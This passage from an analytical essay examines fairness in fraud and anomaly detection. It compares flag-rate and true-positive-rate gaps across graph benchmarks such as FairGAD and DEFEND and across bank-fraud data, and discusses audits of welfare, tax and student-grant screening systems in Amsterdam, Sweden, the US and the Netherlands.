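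A defender of separate thresholds could reply that a shared threshold can also treat people unequally. If rarity adds 0.5 to every score in group B, a shared threshold flags honest members of group B more than twice as often as honest members of group A. Raising group B's threshold would then correct a measurement error rather than grant a concession. The case for separate thresholds is stronger when the operator can show that scores are inflated than when unequal flag rates are the only evidence.

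Allowing an operator to use group membership could also harm the group this was meant to protect. An operator who wanted to catch as many fraudsters as possible with 696 flags would flag everyone whose estimated risk exceeded about 7.9%, which means a threshold of 1.78 for group A and 1.29 for group B. The operator would catch 215 fraudsters instead of 210, but would flag 5.1% of group A and 14.4% of group B. The demographic parity gap would grow to 9.3 points and the equal opportunity gap to 14 points. The operator would also flag about 10% of group B's honest members, compared with under 4% of group A's. A ban on using group membership prevents both this and the adjustments that close a gap.

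Methods such as FairOD formally comply with a ban on using group membership, since the finished detector never receives the group label. But training uses that label to decide how much each feature counts, so group membership still affects every score. Anyone can read the adjustment from a pair of group thresholds, but an adjustment spread across a neural network's weights is hard to inspect or challenge.

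FairOD and Deep Fair SVDD need group membership only for the training cases, while separate thresholds need it for everyone the detector scores. If that information is sensitive, separate thresholds could be hard to reconcile with the EU's Article 4a. The article requires organisations to delete such data once they have corrected the bias, but separate thresholds use the group label in every decision, so the correction continues for as long as the detector is in use.

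## Benchmark results where the gaps move together or apart

When base rates differ, closing the demographic parity gap can open an equal opportunity gap, as the thresholds of 1.59 and 1.86 do in the running example. Researchers have to measure both gaps before and after an adjustment to find out how often this happens in practice. Most available measurements come from social networks.

### The FairGAD benchmark

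FairGAD is a benchmark for finding anomalies in graphs where each point is a person and each line is a connection between two people. Neo and colleagues built it from real activity on Reddit and Twitter because earlier graph data sets had artificial connections, no anomaly labels, or no sensitive attribute. The groups are left-leaning and right-leaning users, and the true anomalies are users who spread misinformation.

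| | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 9,892 | 47,712 |
| Connections | 1,211,748 | 468,697 |
| Meaning of a connection | Both posted in the same forum within 24 hours | One follows the other |
| Misinformation spreaders | 13.7% of users | 6.7% of users |
| Smaller political group | 13% of users | 12% of users |

Both labels depend on the news sites a user linked to. Users count as right-leaning if they linked more often to right-leaning sites than to left-leaning ones, and as true anomalies if they linked more often to misinformation sites than to real news. A single link can count towards both labels, so part of the association between politics and misinformation may come from the lists of sites.

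Neither Neo and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues, who reused the data, report base rates for the two political groups, which would show how much conflict to expect. Neo and colleagues do report a correlation between political leaning and misinformation of 0.80 on Reddit and 0.90 on Twitter. The Twitter figure is too high for an ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no labels. With these group sizes, the maximum is about 0.72, which would require every spreader to belong to the smaller group. The correlations suggest that the base rates differ, but we can't safely use them to calculate those rates.

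The benchmark covers four graph detectors. DOMINANT is an autoencoder that reconstructs each user's features and connections, and CONAD does the same but also trains on artificial anomalies. CoLA compares users with their neighbours. VGOD combines feature reconstruction with a measure of how much a user's neighbours vary.

### An apparent reversal on Reddit

The published results for Reddit seem to show the two measures favouring different detectors. CoLA has the smaller flag-rate gap and CONAD the smaller TPR gap, and the differences are far larger than the variation over twenty runs. Chang and colleagues later tested the same detectors on the same data and found no such reversal:

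| Detector and source | Flag-rate gap | TPR gap | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, Neo and colleagues | 3.5 points | 17.7 points | 0.45 | 0.032 |
| CoLA, Chang and colleagues | 5.0 points | 4.1 points | 0.45 | 0.179 |
| CONAD, Neo and colleagues | 13.2 points | 5.5 points | 0.61 | 0.200 |
| CONAD, Chang and colleagues | 13.3 points | 5.7 points | 0.61 | 0.200 |

The reversal probably comes from a misprint. AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve, roughly a detector's average precision across thresholds. With 13.7% true anomalies, even a detector that ranked every spreader last would have an AUPRC of about 0.07, so 0.032 is impossible. If CoLA's TPR gap and AUPRC were swapped in the table, the correct values are 3.2 points and 0.177, close to what Chang and colleagues found.

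The same mistake would explain an odd result elsewhere in the paper. When Neo and colleagues removed political leaning from the users' features, the TPR gaps of the other three detectors hardly changed, but CoLA's seemed to fall from 17.7 points to 3.5. If CoLA's gap was 3.2 points before the removal, it hardly changed either.

With the values swapped, CoLA has the smaller gap on both measures. Its AUROC of 0.45 means it ranks users slightly worse than chance, which neither gap shows.

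### Before and after 57 adjustments

Chang and colleagues ran a larger test while developing DEFEND, a graph detector designed to be fair. DEFEND first learns two descriptions of each user, one that helps predict the user's group and one that should not. It then reconstructs the user's features mainly from the second description and uses the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. A penalty during training discourages correlation between this error and the predicted group.

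Chang and colleagues applied five existing fairness adjustments to the four graph detectors, using the Reddit, Twitter and Credit datasets. Credit contains 30,000 credit-card users, grouped by age, and its true anomalies are people who default on payments. Two adjustments change the data before training. FairWalk replaces users' features with descriptions learned from random paths through the network, steering those paths towards the smaller group, and EDITS alters features and connections to make the groups more alike. The other three, FairOD, HIN and Correlation, add fairness penalties to the training.

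Three combinations ran out of memory on Reddit, which leaves 57 comparisons, each averaged over ten runs:

| Data set | Comparisons | Both gaps narrowed | Both gaps widened | Gaps moved apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 20 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Reddit | 17 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Credit | 20 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 57 | 36 | 16 | 5 |

In the five cases where the gaps moved apart, neither gap changed by more than 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. When the gaps moved together, many of the changes were also too small to distinguish from chance, but some were large. For example, FairWalk cut CONAD's flag-rate gap on Reddit from 13.3 points to 2.5, and its TPR gap from 5.7 to 2.5.

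Neo and colleagues found that EDITS widened both gaps on the Twitter dataset for every detector except CoLA, while Chang and colleagues found that it widened both only for VGOD. In both papers, however, the two gaps moved together for DOMINANT, CONAD and VGOD.

The two gaps can move in the same direction by different amounts. On Reddit, VGOD started with a flag-rate gap of 42.5 points and a TPR gap of 46.8. HIN cut the flag-rate gap by 58% and the TPR gap by 35%, while FairWalk cut them by 25% and 36%. An operator would clearly prefer HIN for reducing the flag-rate gap, but would have little reason to choose between the two methods if only the TPR gap mattered.

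### Whether weak detectors explain the pattern

One possible explanation is that most of these detectors are weak. If a detector's TPR is close to its FPR, each group's TPR is also close to its flag rate, so the two gaps are nearly the same. Rearranging the flag-rate formula makes this exact:

TPR − flag rate = (1 − base rate) × (TPR − FPR)

Weak detectors were common. Of the 57 adjusted detectors, 43 had an AUROC below 0.60, and 16 of those were below 0.50. If a ROC curve is concave, the TPR can exceed the FPR by at most 2 × AUROC − 1. For DOMINANT on Twitter, which had an AUROC of 0.56, that limit is 12 percentage points. If the same limit holds in each group and base rates differ by 20 points, a detector with equalised odds would have a flag-rate gap of at most 2.4 points, so equalised odds would conflict little with demographic parity.

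VGOD had an AUROC of 0.74 on Twitter and 0.72 on Reddit before adjustment. By the same calculation, the flag-rate gap can reach 9.6 points at an AUROC of 0.74, so a conflict should be easier to see. But of the nine adjustments to VGOD on these networks, eight narrowed both gaps and one widened both, so a weak detector does not explain why the gaps moved together here. The five adjustments that moved the gaps in opposite directions were all to detectors with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.57.

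A better explanation is that the gaps started far from the point where they conflict. In the earlier example where everyone in group B scored 0.5 points too high, raising the group's threshold narrows the flag-rate gap from 10.7 points to 2.8 and the TPR gap from 13 to 0. Raising it further narrows the flag-rate gap but widens the TPR gap, which reaches −9 when the flag rates are equal.

Both papers report gaps as absolute values, which would hide even this conflict. A table in their format would show the flag-rate gap falling from 10.7 to 0 and the TPR gap falling from 13 to 9, so the example would count as one where both gaps narrowed.

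The Correlation penalty may have brought VGOD close to this turning point on Twitter. It cut the flag-rate gap from 12.6 points to 5.2 and the TPR gap from 11.5 to 0.8. If the remaining 5.2 points come from a difference in base rates, removing them could widen the TPR gap again. But they could also come from extra false flags in one group, and the published results are not enough to tell which.

On Twitter, DEFEND left a flag-rate gap of 0.7 points and a TPR gap of 0.8 points, with an AUROC of 0.76. Chang and colleagues did not report FPRs by group, so these results do not contradict the theorem about equal flag rates and equalised odds. If right-leaning users do spread misinformation more often, gaps this small mean that either DEFEND wrongly flags left-leaning users more often or its TPR is close to its FPR at the chosen threshold.

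The correlation penalty made DEFEND fairer on Twitter but less accurate. Without it, DEFEND had an AUROC of 0.88 and gaps of about 16 and 15 points. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from using politics as a shortcut, since Neo and colleagues point out that guessing from a user's political leaning alone could be highly accurate on their data.

### Graph autoencoders with artificial anomalies

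*Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called DECAF-GAD on three graph autoencoders. During training, the method switches each person's recorded group and penalises the detector if part of its output changes. The data covered bank clients in Germany, defendants on bail, the people in the Credit dataset and a synthetic network.

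The researchers created the anomalies by joining sets of people into tight clusters until 5% of each network was anomalous. If they chose these people without regard to group, the groups would have had similar base rates, which would remove the main reason to expect a conflict between the two gaps.

Both gaps narrowed in eight of the 11 comparisons. In the other three, all on the German data, the flag-rate gap stayed the same to two decimal places. In one of these, the TPR gap widened from 11.2 points to 16.0, although Wang and colleagues describe the fairness improvement on real data as consistent. The German network has only 1,000 people, and therefore about 50 anomalies, so its TPRs are imprecise.

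When anomalies are rare, a large TPR gap can have little effect on flag rates, as in the Credit results. The autoencoder DONE had a TPR gap of 28.9 points but a flag-rate gap of only 2.7. DECAF-GAD cut the TPR gap by 13.8 points. With 5% anomalies, that should reduce the flag-rate gap by about 0.7 points if nothing else changed, based on the split of the demographic parity gap. The actual reduction was 0.6. DECAF-GAD also lowered AUROC from 0.86 to 0.69. An auditor who looked only at flag rates would have missed this loss and most of the improvement in the TPR gap.

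### Bank-account fraud

The Bank Account Fraud suite, the synthetic bank data that Jesus and colleagues created, allows a more direct test. It has six versions of a million applications each, and in some of them fraud rates differ by age:

| Version | Fraud rate, younger applicants | Fraud rate, older applicants | Older applicants' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.9% | 1.8% | 23% |
| Variant I | 1.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
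| Variant II | 0.4% | 1.9% | 50% |
| Variant IV, training months | 0.3% | 1.7% | 50% |
| Variant IV, test months | 1.5% | 1.5% | 50% |

Variants III and V have equal fraud rates across groups, but fraud is easier to detect in one group. In Variant V, this difference exists only during the training months.

Jesus and colleagues compared FPRs rather than the two gaps. They were surprised that models trained on Variant II were about as fair by this measure as those trained on the base version, despite the larger difference in fraud rates. But a higher fraud rate can raise a group's flag rate without changing its FPR. For example, if both groups had a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 5%, their flag rates in Variant II would be about 5.2% and 5.9%.

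*GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) measured both gaps on data from Variant II. Its method, also called GFLC, is designed to correct wrong fraud labels before a model is trained on them. It prioritizes labels to which a classifier assigns low confidence, labels that differ from those of similar applicants, and labels that, if changed, would bring the groups' recorded fraud rates closer together. It then changes enough labels to bring each group's recorded rate within 5% of the overall rate.

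The researchers deliberately mislabelled some older applicants and compared GFLC with an earlier correction method from *Fair-OBNC* (2024). With 5% of these labels wrong, GFLC kept the groups' flag rates almost equal at every threshold, and its TPR gap stayed near 5 points. With the earlier method, one group's flag rate fell to about a twentieth of the other's at the highest threshold, and the TPR gap peaked at about 18 points. GFLC therefore had both better parity and a smaller TPR gap at most thresholds. The comparison may favour GFLC because the earlier method's results are averages over 50 randomly chosen settings.

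It also leaves out unequal fraud rates, because Sulaiman and Roy shuffled the age column before adding errors, as had been done for the earlier method. This broke any link between age and fraud and gave both groups the same base rate, about 1.15%.

On the original Variant II, GFLC would have to change correct labels to reach its target. In a million correctly labelled applications, it would relabel about 3,500 frauds in the older group as honest and about 3,500 honest applications in the younger group as frauds. The first change would remove the fraud label from roughly 30% of all frauds. A model trained on those labels would probably catch a smaller share of the older group's frauds.

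*Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) measured fairness by flag rates, on data where fraud rates were unequal. In its version of the base data, 3.5% of older applicants and 1.0% of younger ones were frauds. A naive Bayes classifier flagged older applicants at 15.7 times the rate of younger ones, which is about 4.5 times the ratio of their fraud rates (the bias amplification).

After the researchers balanced the data by age and fraud, the ratio fell to 1.14. They also report 79% precision, with 72% of frauds caught and 75% of cases classified correctly. These figures can't all be true if only 1.1% of applications are fraudulent, so the test data must have been balanced too. Half of the applications in each group would then be fraudulent, and the base rates would again be equal.

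### How many clear conflicts there are

None of the 68 graph comparisons is a clear case of one gap narrowing while the other widened. The table lists the five small opposite movements and one larger candidate from the earlier tests of Deep Fair SVDD, with all gaps in percentage points:

| Adjustment and data | Base rates | Flag-rate gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation on DOMINANT, Twitter | Not reported by group | 4.33 → 4.22 | 4.51 → 4.58 |
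| Correlation on CONAD, Twitter | Not reported by group | 4.08 → 4.00 | 4.48 → 4.52 |
| HIN on CoLA, Reddit | Not reported by group | 4.95 → 4.58 | 4.06 → 4.43 |
| FairOD on CONAD, Credit | Not reported by group | 3.91 → 4.10 | 4.19 → 4.02 |
| HIN on CoLA, Credit | Not reported by group | 3.04 → 3.06 | 1.48 → 1.45 |
| Deep SVDD replaced by Deep Fair SVDD, Adult | 50% in both groups | 7.4 → 3.0 | 6.9 → 8.6 |

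The last row is the only one where either gap narrowed substantially, but the base rates there are equal and the TPR gap rose by only 1.7 points.

Asiaee and Aryan measured a larger trade-off with separate thresholds, but it does not count either, because their models learned from labels and the gap that widened was in equalised odds, which covers false positive rates as well as TPRs.

More general research on classifiers trained with labels also finds trade-offs. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports tests on the COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and bank-marketing datasets. Existing fairness adjustments moved unfairness from one measure to another, while more accurate predictions reduced total unfairness.

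## Audits of fraud and tax-checking systems

Auditors have examined several systems that public agencies use to choose people for checks, including a welfare model in Amsterdam, a benefits model in Sweden, tax audits in the United States and student-grant checks in the Netherlands. None of these four appears to be an anomaly detector. Amsterdam built a supervised risk model, which learns from labelled past cases, and Sweden's model was probably of the same type. The US tax authority combines rules with scoring models, and the Dutch student-grant agency scored people on three characteristics. But all four systems produce flags, so the same rates apply to them.

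Even without labels, an auditor can use flag rates to calculate how much base rates would at least have to differ to explain the gap between groups. If a system does better than chance and has the same error rates in two groups, the ratio of flag rates cannot exceed the ratio of base rates, because false alarms bring it closer to 1. If an agency flags one group six times as often as another, either wrongdoing is at least six times as common in that group or the error rates differ.

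### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's Smart Check scored welfare applications on 15 features. The city sent applications scoring above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. For Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, journalists designed tests that the city ran on its own records, because data protection law prevented it from sharing them.

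The training labels came from past investigations. Caseworkers had judged more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", although the city's usual process flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. These are the results for the first version of the model, with the last two rows calculated from the others:

| Rate | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch applicants |
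|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 44% | 59% |

The demographic parity gap is 18.5 percentage points and the equal opportunity gap is about 15. Both measures show a disparity against non-Dutch applicants, who were more likely to be investigated whether or not their applications warranted it. The same decomposition as before attributes only about 2 points of the demographic parity gap to the difference in base rates, and about 8 each to the TPR and FPR gaps. Only the false discovery rate was worse for Dutch citizens, whose flags were more often wrong.

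The city chose to compare the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on efficiency. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. The gap rose to 70% under the false positive rate, which counts only normal cases, because normal cases made up a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants.

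To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality. Western and non-Western applicants were then wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, but the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents. Lighthouse Reports says such trade-offs are mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ. But cutting the non-Dutch FPR to 25.9% without changing the TPR would have reduced the gap in flag rates from 18.5 points to about 11, while widening the gap in false discovery rates.

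The city used the corrected model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. The bias reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The number of investigations increased, but the share that found a problem barely rose. The threshold was probably too low because problems were much more common in the training data than among real applicants, which would explain the extra flags but not why the bias reversed.

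Before the pilot ended, the city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, also believed that the early results had vindicated the approach, according to the Pulitzer Center. The city shelved the model in late November 2023.

### Sweden's parental-benefit model

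The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to select parents for investigation when they claimed compensation for staying at home with a sick child. The agency refused to release its code or the model's inputs, so Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* uses the results of 6,129 investigations from 2017, obtained through the agency's supervisory body, the ISF. The model had selected 5,082 of these cases, and the other 1,047 were a random sample, which allowed the journalists to estimate base rates. A true anomaly here is any mistake on an application, deliberate or not.

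| Group, compared with everyone else | Ratio of flag rates | Ratio of FPRs | Ratio of precisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| People with a foreign background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| People without a degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| People earning below the median | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The model flagged only about 0.5% of 977,730 applicants, so these gaps are tiny in percentage points and the ratios are more informative. A ratio of 1.5 means the model flagged about 0.4% of men and 0.6% of women. The true positive rates are also low. If 20% of applications contain a mistake, as the agency found in a random sample, the 5,082 correct flags would cover under 3% of the applications with mistakes.

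The result for women is the clearest. If the system's error rates were equal for women and men, women would have to make mistakes at least 1.5 times as often as men to explain the flag rates, but in the random sample they made them no more often. The sample is small, so if about 20% of applications contain mistakes, the margin of error for the difference between women and men is about 5 percentage points. A ratio of 1.5 would require a larger difference, such as 24% against 16%.

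In 2018, the ISF had already compared each group's share of the mistakes in the random sample with its share of the mistakes the model found. These shares match when the model catches the same proportion of each group's mistakes, so the ISF was in effect testing equal opportunity. It concluded that the model did not meet the standard of equal treatment. The journalists also compared each group's share of mistakes with its share of all flags, which tests whether bias amplification equals 1. All four groups in the table were overrepresented on both comparisons, so the model failed both demographic parity and equal opportunity.

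The agency responded that it was unclear whether the ISF's tests were accepted ways of testing equal treatment. It later designed its own procedure, which begins with a loose version of demographic parity. A group fails if its share of the flagged set is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Women made up 56% of the random sample and men 44%, so women could make up almost 78% of the flagged set before men's share fell to half and failed the test. A woman would then be nearly 2.8 times as likely as a man to be flagged.

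Only groups that fail this test go on to a second test, which compares their share of all flags with their share of correct flags. When Lighthouse Reports applied the procedure to the 2017 data, only people with a degree failed the first test, because their share had halved. They passed the second test, so the agency could have kept using the model unchanged.

The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that wrongful selection is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision, and that its models are more accurate than random selection. But being investigated is itself a burden, and a model that is more accurate than random selection can still produce large differences between groups.

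The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, but the welfare agency stopped using the model that summer. IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The welfare agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped in order to assess compliance with the EU's AI Act (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*). It had no plans to use the model again, partly because employers now send it data on absences.

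In April 2026, the Swedish National Audit Office published a broader audit, *Neglected preventive work to counteract ethnic discrimination in decision making*. It covers seven agencies, including the Social Insurance Agency and the Tax Agency, and concludes that they need to do more to prevent discrimination. It concerns agencies' decisions in general, so it does not settle the dispute over this model.

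### US tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) inferred it from names and neighbourhoods for about 148 million returns from 2014. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points.

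Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports workers on low to moderate incomes. In that group, the lower of the two estimates puts audit rates at 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others. The IRS selected most of these cases with an automated system. The system combines rules and scoring models with internal and external data, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS.

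Audits chosen by that system would give selective labels, so Elzayn and colleagues also used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to compare people who had underreported similar amounts of tax. At every level of underreporting, including none, the IRS audited Black claimants more often. This comparison is close to a test of equalised odds, so the system would also have failed a test that took wrongdoing into account.

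The random audits also show that the base rates depend on what counts as a true anomaly. The researchers simulated auditing the same share of claimants, 1.45%, with different targets:

| How claimants are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
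| Largest total underreporting, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest total underreporting, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Even a perfect system would audit Black claimants more often than others if it looked for overclaimed credits, and less often if it looked for all unpaid tax. Overclaimed credits often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. This error appeared on 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of others'. The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates contribute to this gap, because the rules can prevent someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child. The largest unpaid amounts usually come from hidden business income, and the people who hide the most are disproportionately not Black.

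Targeting overclaimed credits explains only part of the gap. If the IRS had perfect knowledge of overclaims, the gap would be 1.08 points, compared with 1.96 in practice. The errors involving children are 1.6 times as common among Black claimants, while audits are 2.9 times as common. Unequal prediction errors may account for some of the rest. For example, the birth records that the IRS uses to check claims are more likely to lack the father's details when the claimant is Black.

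Changing the target would raise the cost per audit. Auditing a return that claims the credit costs about $370 if it reports substantial business income, compared with $23 if it doesn't. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra tax detected would exceed the extra cost, though the IRS might have to audit fewer claimants in the short term.

The IRS largely accepted the criticism. In May 2023 Werfel, then its commissioner, wrote that Black taxpayers might face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. That September, Werfel (2023) told Congress that internal work had confirmed the general findings. He announced that the IRS would audit far fewer claims for the credit and change how its scoring used information about where children live. KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers* reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of claims for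 the credit but received 43% of the related audits.

The IRS also began testing two machine-learning models, one focused on business expenses. But when TIGTA reviewed the changes in 2025, the IRS had not set measurable goals for reducing the disparity. It agreed to define them and said it aimed to select taxpayers solely by their risk of noncompliance. That aim does not specify whether the risk concerns credits or total tax, and switching between the two reversed the gap in the simulations.

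### Dutch student-grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. To find recipients who actually lived with their parents, the student finance agency DUO gave each recipient a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Staff used the scores and other information to choose whom to investigate and visit.

According to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, the controversy began in 2023, when lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had represented in such cases had a migration background. A few lawyers' clients are not a representative sample, so DUO commissioned the non-profit to study the whole process. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses group totals from the national statistics office, mainly for the 248,650 students who received the grant in 2014.

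The audit treats a step in the process as biased if the mix of groups it selects differs significantly from the mix among all grant recipients. Students with a non-European migration background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a high-risk score, and 6.2 times as likely to be selected by staff for a home visit. They were also 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found no misuse. The risk profile did not include ethnicity, but lower-level vocational education and living close to one's parents were strongly correlated with it.

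If DUO visited selected students in both groups at the same rate, these ratios imply that the share of visits that found nothing was about half as high for students with a non-European background as for the other group (3.0 ÷ 6.2). DUO could therefore have argued that its visits to them were more precise. That would not show that misuse was more common in the group as a whole, because staff had chosen whom to visit. The random sample was too small to show whether it was, so nobody could calculate the equal opportunity gap.

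Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm* reports that the education minister wanted checks based only on random samples until an investigation was complete. The magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that the cabinet later apologised for "indirect discrimination". The government also accepted, in an answer published by the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2024), that type of education was not relevant enough to justify its use in the profile.

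### The dispute over representativeness

Comparing the mix of groups among those selected with the mix in the population tests demographic parity. Bargh and colleagues report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires this comparison when assessing whether an agency's use of profiling to select people discriminates indirectly. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Flag rates can reveal the disadvantage even if, as at DUO, nobody knows how many students in each group broke the rules. The agency then has to justify the rule, and the government concluded that DUO's use of type of education lacked sufficient justification.

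Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre but do not speak for the ministry, object that unequal flag rates can coexist with equal error rates. They cite the student-grant study as an assessment that cannot reveal differences in error rates. They want auditors to examine base rates before relying on representativeness, which they consider irrelevant where only equal error rates matter, as might be so in judicial decisions.

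Past enforcement may have produced the difference in recorded base rates. Algorithm Audit describes a "magnifying glass effect", in which DUO found more misuse among the students it checked more. Even if misuse were equally common in both groups, visiting one group 6.2 times as often could lead DUO to record 6.2 times as much misuse there, which would seem to justify the extra visits.

This reply rules out using enforcement records, but base rates are still worth examining, and random checks avoid the problem. If error rates were equal across groups, DUO's ratio of 6.2 would require misuse to be at least 6.2 times as common among students with a non-European background, for example 12.4% against 2%. Randomly checking 200 students in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. If the checks found similar rates, base rates could not explain the selection. Measuring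 the equal opportunity gap would take far more checks.
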